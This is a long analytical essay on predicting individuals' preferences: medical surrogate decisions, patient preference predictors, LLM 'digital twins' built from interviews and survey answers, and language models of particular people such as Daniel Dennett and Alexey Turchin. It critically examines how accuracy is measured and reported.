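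Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that the same pattern would appear if everybody had a stable attitude but the questions were vague. Each answer would then combine a fixed attitude with a random error, and the correlation would be the same after two years as after four. When Achen corrected for these errors, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. He also found that people with little interest in politics made errors about as large as other people's, which would be surprising if the errors came from having no opinion. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported him by showing that people look much more consistent if we average their answers to many questions on the same subject.

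John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation in 1992, arguing that most people have several, often conflicting, considerations on an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. Suppose someone has seven reasons for a policy and three against. If she answers from one of them at random, she will support the policy 70% of the time. If she thinks of three, each independently 70% likely to favour the policy, and follows the majority, she will support it about 78% of the time.

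This explanation is compatible with much of what Achen found, because the balance of someone's considerations can be stable for years. Averaging that person's answers would reveal the balance, just as averaging a child's acts reveals how often the child cheats. But S's doctors need one decision, and her husband might know every consideration that ever influenced her and still not know which ones she would have thought of when the doctor asked.

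Psychologists such as Paul Slovic go further and argue that people often construct a preference while they are answering, so the way they are asked helps determine the answer. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers described the results as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same results as chances of death. Surgery carried an immediate risk of death but offered better long-term survival, and talk of deaths made the immediate risk more prominent. If someone would choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other, we can't tell from her past which she "really" wanted unless we can say which description counts.

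None of this shows what share of surrogates' errors occur in cases where the patient had no view. Discussion may help so little because patients often had no view to pass on, or because the discussions were too vague. The share probably depends on the illness. In one national survey of 1,311 American adults, 75% said that they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and many of them had probably thought about it before. Far fewer people are likely to have considered whether they would want a feeding tube for six months for a one in five chance of speaking again.

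### Predicting a patient from similar patients

If a rule that uses no information about the patient can predict as well as relatives do, a rule that uses the patient's age, education or religion might do better. Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If a doctor entered these facts into a computer and it reported that 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that situation, the doctor would have strong evidence about what this patient would want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the idea in 2014 as the *patient preference predictor*. They suggested large surveys to record people's characteristics, attitudes and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations.

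Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built such predictors with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. One model used demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have, and a third added richer information about participants' preferences. All three were better than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

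How impressive this result is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 50% did, the best model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than guessing. If 65% did, always predicting yes would have come within 6 points of the model. Outperforming partners is useful to hospitals either way, but it doesn't show how much the models learned about individuals.

Several philosophers object that group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence, however accurate they are. A patient who refused treatment for religious reasons might resent even a correct decision if it was based on her age and postcode. The statistics can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and links this to historical mistrust and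 cultural differences. A model that learns from patients' files may not distinguish a patient who has no order because he wants resuscitation from one who has none because he distrusted the doctor who raised the subject.

### A predictor trained on one patient's words

To answer the objection about group statistics, Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4. Engineers would take a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and perhaps recorded conversations with doctors. They could train it more often on the most relevant documents. Patients could also answer questionnaires or make hypothetical choices while they were well, and relatives could add what they knew. Doctors could then ask the resulting *digital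 twin* about artificial feeding.

The twin would also have to predict how certain the patient was and how she would have wanted others to decide for her. Some people care more about sparing their family the decision than about the treatment itself. Others might object to a prediction based on their social media posts, and Earp and colleagues would let them exclude those posts or refuse a P4 altogether.

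A P4 would rely to some extent on the patient resembling other people, although Earp and colleagues claim that, unlike a predictor based on surveys, it would not if it had enough data about her. Suppose S wrote several emails about her grandmother's stroke but never mentioned what she would want for herself. To predict from those emails whether she would want artificial feeding, the model needs assumptions about how people's feelings about a relative's illness relate to their wishes for themselves, and it can only have learned these from other people's writing.

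Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns a similar point into a dilemma. If the patient's writings contain her view, we can read them and also see when she wrote the words, to whom, and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and present the result in her voice. Marchegiani imagines that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. A model that used this pattern might be right about a patient who does both, but only in the way a survey would be. Marchegiani proposes a program that searches a patient's writings and shows relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and those against a treatment.

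I would not draw the line between present and absent evidence so sharply.

Often no single piece of evidence states a view on the treatment. A woman might have refused to move in with her children, given up driving before anyone asked her to, and written bitterly about a friend's last year in a nursing home. Together these suggest something about how she would regard total dependence, and a good model might detect the pattern even if a search for "feeding tube" found nothing. But Marchegiani is right that a doctor could not tell whether the twin's answer came from such a pattern or from data about the general population. One check would be to put the same question to a model given only the patient's age, sex and background. If the two models always gave the same answer, her writings would have added nothing to the twin's answers.

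Other critics point out that language models can give opposite answers to rephrasings of the same question. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept this in their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but note that people are also sensitive to wording. This defence is weaker than it seems, because a faithful twin should waver only over wordings that would have swayed S, and a model may change its answer because of a polite phrase that she would have ignored.

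Another critic, Schwan, asked whether a P4 should predict the choice that the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. They don't think, for example, that doctors should respect an unconscious patient's earlier refusal of intravenous drugs if he refused only because of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but it requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because someone has to decide that the fear was an obstacle to his values and not one of them. It also makes the predictor harder to test. If the patient said that he would refuse the drugs and the P4 predicts that he would accept them, its builders could count the prediction as a success.

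### Tests on survey answers and invented patients

Earp and colleagues reported in April 2026 that nobody had yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their P4. They are encouraged by a study that simulated about a thousand people from two-hour interviews, but the study's questions were not about medical treatment.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) came closer with a prototype that 15 people trained to speak for them in planning their future care. Participants' reported agreement with it was 86.7%. Fifteen people are too few to give a reliable estimate, and agreement can be easier to achieve than prediction, because someone with no settled view may accept a plausible suggestion and feel that she had thought it all along.

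Two other studies used the language model GPT-4 to predict the choices of synthetic patients. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a statistical model generated 605 patients from an earlier study of real preferences about kidney transplants. Each made six choices between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would have to wait. After seeing one of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another correctly 75.5% of the time, and this rose to 78.2% after it had seen three. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes a similar experiment with 50 synthetic cancer patients who each answered 48 questions. Synthetic patients follow whatever rule generated them, so these scores show that GPT-4 can partly recover such a rule from a few examples, but real patients may not follow one.

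None of these tests compared a prediction with a treatment choice that a patient had actually made. Starke and colleagues predicted what people said in a survey, and people may choose differently when they are ill.

A researcher named Ahmad hopes to go further with patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes his project as still largely conceptual. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and later says it was right. That would leave out everyone who died, and patients who recover may be glad of a treatment they would have refused beforehand. Earp and colleagues suggest also recording the preferences of people who are close to losing capacity and comparing them with predictions made from older data alone. These patients would give their answers before they knew how the treatment had turned out.

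## A thousand people simulated from two-hour interviews

The study that encouraged Earp and colleagues began in the summer of 2024, when a computer program interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer survey questions as each person would and compared its answers with the person's own. They first used OpenAI's GPT-4o and have since rerun the simulations with Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

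The interviewing program read questions aloud, transcribed the replies, and used a language model to decide whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the program might ask which trails they had liked. Its script came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so the researchers had not written the questions to suit their own tests. The interview began with the person's life story and went on to subjects such as family, work, debts, health, religion and race. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

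They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychological experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

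To simulate a participant, the researchers gave the model the interview transcript and told it to answer new questions exactly as that person would. With GPT-4o, they also included notes the model had written about the person from the viewpoint of various social sciences, and had it reason through each possible answer. They dropped the notes and the reasoning step for Opus 5.5 because neither improved its accuracy.

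Some survey questions almost repeated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay while the participant was growing up. A model could get these right by copying. Park and colleagues therefore compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and removed 27 of the 177 survey questions. Opus 5.5 gave these results on the other 150, alongside three comparisons that don't use the model:

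| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

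A model given only demographic facts, such as that someone was a 50-year-old white man and a strong Republican, did about as well as a rule that gave everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview raised the model's score by 9 points, so the interview contained information about individuals that their demographics did not.

### What "85%" means

The study is best known for the figure of 85%. It is easy to take this as the share of answers that the simulations got right, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that it is a *normalised* accuracy:

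normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

Dividing the 69.4% for interviews by the 79.5% for participants' own consistency gives about 87%. Park and colleagues report 88% because they calculate the ratio for each person and then average the ratios. With GPT-4o and the same 150 questions, interviews gave a raw accuracy of 65.6% and a normalised accuracy of 83%. The normalised figure is a little below the original 85%, probably because the revised analysis leaves out questions that the interview had already asked. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) quotes 86% for simulations that had both the interview and the survey answers, which had a raw accuracy of 68.3% with GPT-4o.

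Normalising accuracy to account for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but it exaggerates how much a simulation captures about individuals. Always choosing the most common answer has a raw accuracy of 59.3%, which normalises to 75% (59.3/79.5). The simulation's 85% is therefore only 10 points better than a method that uses no information about the individual.

We can instead score a simulation by how much it closes the 20.2-point gap between the most common answer (59.3) and the person's own consistency (79.5). With Opus 5.5, demographics close about 5% of the gap, the interview half, and the interview and survey answers together two-thirds.

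A normalised accuracy of 100% wouldn't mean perfect knowledge of the person. Because people waver, someone who knew all of a person's usual answers would predict their responses better than the person's own earlier answers would. If the person's two sets of answers agreed 79% of the time and the predictor scored 88%, the normalised accuracy would be 111%.

Averaging the ratios can also be misleading. For the personality questionnaire, Park and colleagues correlated each person's five simulated trait scores with the real ones. The average correlation was 0.86 for simulations that used both interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.95 for participants' own retest. Yet the average normalised score was 1.00, as if the simulations had done as well as the participants. This can happen because a participant with an unusually low retest correlation can have a ratio far above 1. If a participant's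 two sets of answers correlate at 0.4 and the simulation's correlation is 0.8, the ratio is 2. The revised paper gives raw figures in its main text and puts the normalised ones in an appendix.

### A question that most people answer the same way

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and 800 say yes. When they answer it again later, 88% of them repeat their answer. Here is how three methods of predicting the first answers would score:

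| Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | People who said no and whom the method identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict yes for everyone | 80% | 91% | 0 of 200 |
| Predict no for 200 people chosen at random | 68% | 77% | 40 of 200 |
| Predict no for 200 people, using evidence about each of them | 84% | 95% | 120 of 200 |

The method that uses evidence correctly predicts the answers of 120 of the people who said no and 720 of those who said yes. Its predictions reflect a good deal of information about individuals, but they are only 4 percentage points more accurate than predicting yes for everyone.

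Choosing people at random gives the lowest accuracy in the table, yet it reproduces the survey's exact result of 800 yeses and 200 noes. A pollster who only wanted the total could use it, but it would be useless to a woman who wants to know what her late aunt would have said.

Park and colleagues tested for this problem by running Opus 5.5 with no information about the person. This generic simulation gave almost everyone the same answer to any one question. For 200 participants, they then checked whether the other simulations' answers were closer to the generic answers or to the person's own. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic answers 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the person 73%, and when they departed from the generic answer, they matched the person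 about two-thirds of the time.

This is much better evidence than the 85% figure. It shows that a two-hour interview and a long survey can make a model's answers less generic and closer to those of a particular person.

### Answers that the interviews never stated

A simulation may get a question right because the person had already answered it in the interview. To see how often this could happen, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and look for the answer to each of the 150 survey questions. On average, a transcript stated the answers to about 10% of the questions and either stated or implied the answers to 41%.

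In the transcripts, interviewees stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes and 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. They stated outright just 1% or 2% of the answers about attitudes.

Some of the implied answers followed almost logically from what the person had said. A participant who had been on disability benefits for 17 years presumably had no supervisor at work. Other answers depended on background assumptions. One participant said, "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and the model treated this as grounds for inferring their view on the death penalty. Most American progressives oppose it, but some don't, and the transcript did not show whether this person did.

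Some questions had answers that the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, and these are the closest the study has to questions the interview did not address. On these, the simulations based on interviews were still about 5 points more accurate than those based on demographics, compared with 9 points over all the questions. The 5-point figure is uncertain because the same model both answered the questions and judged what the transcripts implied.

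Knowing how other people answer a question can improve the background assumptions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers and tested it on others. When the model had interviews and survey answers, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Opus 5.5's. The same model fine-tuned with only demographic facts about each person reached 62.2%. Learning how people in general answer a question therefore helped most when the model also had a detailed record of the individual.

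### Choices with money at stake

The economic games had less in common with the interview. In one, the participant received $5 and decided how much to give to another participant. In another, four participants each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. No transcript stated how the participant would play, and the model found grounds to infer it in only about 5% of cases.

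More information about the person did not make the predictions more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

The paper also reports correlations of around 0.5 between simulated and real choices, but these compare a person's five choices with the simulation's five. A model can therefore do well by predicting that people generally hand over more in some games than in others. Within a single game, where the correlation reflects how well the model predicts who is more generous than whom, the average was 0.11 when the model was given the interview and 0.04 when it was given demographics. Between participants' own two attempts it was 0.44.

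The personality results have a similar weakness. Simulations based on demographics correlated at 0.73 with people's trait profiles, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from giving everyone the average scores. Simulations based on the interview had an average error of 0.57, and those based on both the interview and survey answers had one of 0.47, so the extra information did help to tell people's personalities apart.

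Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake. The participants were also rather inconsistent, and made the same choice only about half the time when they repeated a game two weeks later.

The simulations were too consistent. When the researchers ran them twice, the simulations made the same choice in 89% of games and gave the same answer to 96% of the survey questions, compared with 80% for the people themselves. If Jones had an 80% chance of going into the burning house, simulations like these might show him going in nearly every time.

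The simulations also exaggerated differences between groups. In one experiment, people imagined working as typists and decided whether to offer a client a free sample. Some read that they needed the money, and others that they were only earning extra spending money. The reason for working had a modest effect on real participants' choices. In the simulations based on demographics, all 513 simulated people in one group chose one answer, and all but one of the 539 in the other group chose the opposite. Simulations based on interviews exaggerated less, but their effects across the five experiments were still typically about five times too large.

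### Digital twins built from 500 answers

In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues published *Twin-2K-500*, a survey dataset for building and testing digital twins. It covers 2,058 Americans, who answered questions about their demographics, personality, economic preferences and thinking skills. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), a model receives each person's answers to 500 questions and has to predict their answers to 88 held-out questions from 17 tasks. In one task, people say whether they would buy various products at the prices shown.

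According to Wang and colleagues, the original twins predicted 71.7% of the held-out answers correctly. People agreed with their own earlier answers about 81.7% of the time, so the normalised accuracy was 87.7%, close to the figures for simulations based on interviews. The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for. Here again, we cannot tell from the 87.7% how much the twins captured about individuals unless we know how accurate it would have been to predict the most common answer to each question.

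Many of the same researchers, led by Tianyi Peng, then tested twins from this dataset in 19 new studies. They called the twins "funhouse mirrors" because the twins distorted people in systematic ways. Park and colleagues summarise the results: the twins' answers stayed close to those the model gives without any personal information, and varied too little from one twin to another. The twins often resembled a demographic stereotype more than the real person, and they were more knowledgeable and rational than people are. Giving a twin more than 500 of a person's answers was barely better than giving it demographics alone. Deng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the correlation between twins and people was weak.

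This seems to conflict with what Park and colleagues found when they applied some of the same tests to their own simulations. Their newer model may partly explain the difference, but their survey questions also resembled one another more closely. To predict what someone thinks of sex before marriage, for instance, their model could use the same person's answer about sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. A twin predicting behaviour in a new experiment may have nothing so relevant to use. The economic games were a harder test of this kind, and a richer record helped Park and colleagues' simulations very little on them.

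### The right average for the wrong people

Wang and colleagues examined whether digital twins could replace some of the people in a study. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with twins from Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which individuals differed from the average.

If we shuffle a set of simulated answers so that each person is matched with somebody else's, the average and spread of the answers stay the same. Simulations could therefore pass a test that compares only averages even if each one perfectly copied the wrong person.

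How much a twin can add depends on its correlation with the person. Suppose researchers want the average answer to a question. They have real answers from 1,000 people, along with twins of those people and of a very large number of others like them. They can use the real answers to correct any overall error in the twins. In the best case, their estimate becomes as precise as one from a larger sample of real people:

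equivalent sample = 1,000 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own. If r is 0.5, the twins are worth 333 extra people. If r is 0.11, the average within each game for the interview simulations, they are worth about 12. Correcting the twins with real answers can remove their overall error, but it can't add missing information about individuals.

Wang and colleagues wondered whether the twins did poorly because many of the tasks had no obvious connection to the personal information the twins had received. So they added a study of how members of each American party think the other side sees them, since a person's party should be directly relevant. They also tried several models and ways of describing each person. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of real people needed.

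A model whose predictions stay near the average will be most wrong about unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four language models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire on their behalf. They compared the results with each model's answers without the posts and with scores drawn at random from the general population. Reading the posts did not consistently improve the models' accuracy.

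The models were more accurate for people with middling scores. For people with very high or very low scores, they often gave answers near the middle, or did well at one extreme and badly at the other. If a model gives everyone a 3 on a five-point scale of extraversion, it will be right about people who score 3 but wrong by 2 points about the most outgoing people, who score 5.

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's actual trait scores in place of the posts. GPT-4 was the best at turning these into suitable answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least part of the difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. The study's models, which also included Llama 3.1, are now old, and newer ones may do better. Facebook posts also differ from interviews, because people choose what to post and nobody asks them to explain it.

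### Seven answers in place of a whole survey

Deng and colleagues thought the problem might be the relevance of the information rather than its quantity. They used the shopping task in Twin-2K-500, in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. A small language model first read each person's full survey answers and predicted their purchases. The researchers then developed a procedure to find the few answers that mattered. It selected seven, four about how easily the person spends money and three about whether the person likes distinctive brands. It also produced instructions for using them, such as considering the brand questions only when a product is clearly mainstream or distinctive.

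The researchers developed these instructions with 20 people and 20 products, and tested them on 30 other people and the other 20 products. Each person had answered the purchase questions twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases. With the full survey, the model correctly predicted 57% of the first answers and 56% of the second. With only the seven relevant answers and the instructions, it predicted 62% and 63%. Larger models that read the full survey scored between 59% and 61%.

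In one case, the model had to predict whether someone would buy chicken wings from Great Value, a mainstream brand, for $12.98. It predicted yes when given the full survey, but when given the seven answers, which showed that the person strongly avoided mainstream brands, it predicted no, which matched the person's actual answer.

This is a sensible prediction about an individual, but another of their tests suggests that such cases contributed little to the overall score. Deng and colleagues trained simple decision trees on real purchases, using facts about each product and the same seven answers about each person. A decision tree predicts by checking a short series of conditions, such as whether the price is above a certain level. One tree was right 65.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the people, so that the tree predicted each person's purchases from someone else's answers,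 it made exactly the same predictions.

Another tree used two summary scores, one for restraint in spending and one for taste in brands. It was right 68.5% of the time with the right person's scores and 65.2% with someone else's. The right person's scores therefore added about 3 percentage points, and the rest of the tree's accuracy came from what it had learnt about products and shoppers in general. Both trees did better with the wrong person's answers than the language model did with the right ones, though the trees had the advantage of learning directly from other people's purchases.

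Deng and colleagues also tried their method on a set of questions about cognitive biases, such as how people judge small risks. They tested nine selections of personal information on about 20 people. None detectably changed the model's score, which was about 69% without any personal information. A reader who saw only that score might have wrongly concluded that the model had detailed information about these people.

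### Whether a longer record helps

The amount of text about a person had little effect on accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, the simulations' accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Reducing the interviews to bullet points, which removed the participants' own way of speaking, lowered accuracy to 68.7%. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving models more of a person's posts did not systematically reduce the models' errors.

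Adding a different kind of record, the survey answers, to the full interview raised accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the last 80% of the interview did. Interviews were better for predicting people's background, work and religion, and survey answers were better for predicting their attitudes. Similarly, we would learn more about a shopper's taste for mangoes from one question about them than from another purchase of apples.

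Park and colleagues tested the simulations on answers that participants gave in the same round of the study as the interviews and survey answers used to build them. When the researchers used answers from two weeks later instead, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for simulations based on both interviews and surveys, and from 69.4% to 68.5% for those based on interviews alone. Perhaps the fall was larger with surveys because the survey answers partly reflected how people happened to be thinking that day. *Identity from the Outside* calls the study the best evidence so far on how well a model can match a particular person, but notes that it did not follow people over time or ask those who knew them well to judge the simulations.

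## Models built from a person's own writings

A philosopher who has published for fifty years leaves a far longer record than a two-hour interview does. In 2022 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby built a model of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on millions of words of his writing. They had already tried modelling Immanuel Kant, but according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, because Dennett was alive, they could ask him what he thought of the model's answers.

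Dennett wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of ten questions, on subjects such as God, free will and whether dogs feel pain. The researchers then put the same questions to the model in the form of an interview and had it answer as Dennett. In *Results* (2022), a blog post, Schwitzgebel explains that they cut each of the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's own and threw out about a third for mechanical reasons, such as being too short. They kept the first four remaining answers to each question, regardless of quality. People then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

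| Participants | Correct choices | Answers recognised, if all other choices were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 51% | 39% |
| 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 48% | 35% |
| 98 online participants with college degrees | 24% | 5% |

The last column assumes that a participant recognises Dennett's answer in a share k of cases and guesses among all five answers in the rest, which gives a score of k + (1 − k)/5. This is a rough guide, because an expert could often rule out one or two answers without recognising the right one. The score also depends on the number of machine answers. Under the same assumption, the experts would have scored about 69% with one machine answer per question instead of four.

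Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Strasser published the study as *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They had expected the experts to get at least 80% right, but only one of the 25 got nine of the ten questions right, and none got all ten. The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, perhaps because more than half of them reported graduate degrees in philosophy. Eric Schwitzgebel stressed that in a long conversation with the model, experts would soon have noticed that it wasn't Dennett. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

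### Sounding like Dennett and agreeing with him

The quiz measured whether readers could tell which answer Dennett had written. They could sometimes do this without knowing anything about his views. One blog reader noticed that Dennett used first names for people he knew, while the model used surnames. Another looked for clues in the dashes, although the researchers had made them all uniform to prevent this.

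An expert could also know Dennett's views well and still choose the wrong answer. When the researchers asked whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make something with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked this answer, while 11 picked a machine-generated answer that claimed some robots already have beliefs and cited Rodney Brooks's work at MIT.

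Those eleven had good reason for their choice. Dennett was famous for the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He thought this works even for a chess computer. He later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he did regard chess computers as very limited agents of this kind. The machine's answer was arguably closer to what he had argued for decades than the joke he wrote for the quiz was. Scoring the model by whether it agreed with that one reply would have counted its answer as a mistake.

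The model also gave conflicting answers to the robot question. One answer was that some robots already have beliefs. Another was that the task is very difficult and that the speaker knew of no one working on it. Either might pass for Dennett's, but he could hardly have believed both. To find out which view the model tends to give as his, we would have to ask it the question many times and count the answers, and the count might not favour either.

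Eleven experts again chose one of the model's answers to the question about free will. That answer began by distinguishing different kinds of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. *Compatibilists*, who think we can have free will even if prior causes determine everything we do, commonly make this distinction. Dennett was a compatibilist, so the answer roughly fits his view. But it would also fit many other philosophers' views, and a model trained on none of Dennett's writing could have produced it.

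Another of the model's answers to that question included the claim that Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year. The book came out in 2003, so this is an answer Dennett might have given in 2002. Works written over half a century contain an author's opinions at many ages, and the researchers' question did not specify which age the answer should reflect.

Dennett's verdict is better evidence about his views than the quiz scores. He told Vice that most of the 40 machine answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or obvious failures to understand him, and that a few of the best contained something he "would sign on to without further ado". Even those few are not clearly successful predictions of what he would write, because people can agree with sentences they would never have thought of writing.

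A test of content would compare positions instead of prose. The author would answer new questions before seeing the model's answers. Someone would then rewrite both sets in the same plain style, and judges would decide whether each pair took the same position. The test would also need to measure how well the model does without the author's works, and how often the author repeats their own answers some months later. Park and colleagues' survey questions were a simpler test of this kind, and removing people's way of speaking from their interviews hardly lowered the simulations' accuracy. A model can therefore predict many of someone's opinions without sounding like them. Nobody can now run the fuller test on Dennett, who died in 2024.

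### Lucretius on a machine he never heard of

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, warned Vice that GPT-3 relied on statistics about language and would "make stuff up" on subjects where it lacked those statistics. Newer models are much better informed, but the warning still applies to questions that an author never addressed, because nobody can look up the author's answer and compare it with the model's.

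Kelly Truelove built a model called LucretiusGPT from the writings of Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out Epicurus's philosophy in verse. He asked it what Epicurus would have thought of the *experience machine*, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine would give you any experiences you wanted, and you would not be able to tell that they weren't real. The model's answer, printed in Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*, was that Epicurus would probably refuse to plug in. Epicurus believed that pleasure is the highest good, but by pleasure he mainly meant tranquillity and freedom from pain, and according to the model the machine offers only an illusion of these.

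The answer Truelove's model gave is reasonable, but a careful reader could defend the opposite one from the same texts. If the machine kept someone calm and free of pain for life, the calm wouldn't obviously be illusory. Epicurus valued knowledge of nature, but some of what he wrote suggests that he valued it because it frees us from fear, and the machine could do that too.

One commenter on the article argued that when we extend a historical figure's views to matters he never considered, we are doing original philosophy inspired by him. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran defended using such models by arguing that a good objection is good whoever or whatever produced it. I think both are right, because we can learn from the argument about the machine without claiming that Epicurus would have made it. A third commenter thought a better use would be to train a model on everything Kant wrote and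 ask it about obscure texts that the commenter himself would never have time to read. He could check its answers because they are in the record.

### Alexey Turchin's model of himself

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher who writes about global risks and life extension, has built a model of himself that he can question and correct. He calls the method *sideloading*, a term from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man builds a model of himself to help his son after his death. Turchin writes a book-length prompt and gives it to an ordinary language model with instructions to play him, rather than fine-tuning a model as the researchers did with Dennett (Turchin and Sitelew, *Sideloading*, 2024).

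He sorts the information about himself into three levels. *Core facts*, such as his age, native language and lasting traits, affect his everyday behaviour. They go into the main prompt, which the model processes in full for every answer. *Long-term memory* contains things he would recall only if reminded, such as the name of his school literature teacher. The program retrieves these from a separate store when they seem relevant. *Historical facts* are things his archive records but he has often forgotten. He uses them only as a source of new facts for the other two levels.

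Separating the core facts from the archive prevents two mistakes. The model would mention the teacher far too often if her name were among the core facts, and it might describe 1989 better than Turchin could from memory if it could freely consult the archive. Biographers face a similar problem, because a letter from 1989 shows what someone did that year but not whether he still remembered it thirty years later.

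The instructions also place the simulated Turchin at home on an ordinary day, when a friend sends him a message. In Turchin's experiments, extreme situations such as waking up resurrected led to behaviour that had more to do with the situation than with his personality. The ordinary setting is sensible for a chatbot, but everyday conversation does not test the model where it might matter most. Turchin and Sitelew themselves say that an ideal model would make the same high-stakes decisions as the person, such as whether to emigrate when his country invades its neighbour.

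After about a month's work, Turchin estimated that 70% of the model's answers about the facts of his life were correct. He put its accuracy on his style and personality at 20% and its ability to produce valuable new ideas at almost zero. These are his own estimates, not the results of a blind test. The 70% partly reflects his preparation, because he knew what sort of questions to expect and had already written down many of the answers. He thought his files contained only about a tenth of the memories he could have put into words.

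Turchin's model apparently got facts about him right but did not sound much like him, whereas Dennett's often sounded like him but sometimes got his views wrong. These results are only roughly comparable, because Turchin judged an imitation of himself, while most of the people who judged Dennett's model had never met him and may have missed wording that he would recognise as unlike his own.

To test whether the model could produce new ideas, Turchin asked it to write an interesting tweet, and the result was usually banal. Even a brilliant tweet would have left open whether Turchin would have had the same idea.

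He also found that the model sometimes portrayed him as more vulgar and aggressive than he is, and invented memories to match. He blamed stereotypes about Russians his age. If he was right, those stereotypes were overriding hundreds of pages about him.

### What a living subject can correct

When the model gets a fact wrong, Turchin adds the correct one to his files. When it gets the tone wrong, he adds an example of how he talks or an instruction such as "be less rude". He also keeps a list of words and expressions he wouldn't use, and adds to it when the model produces a new one.

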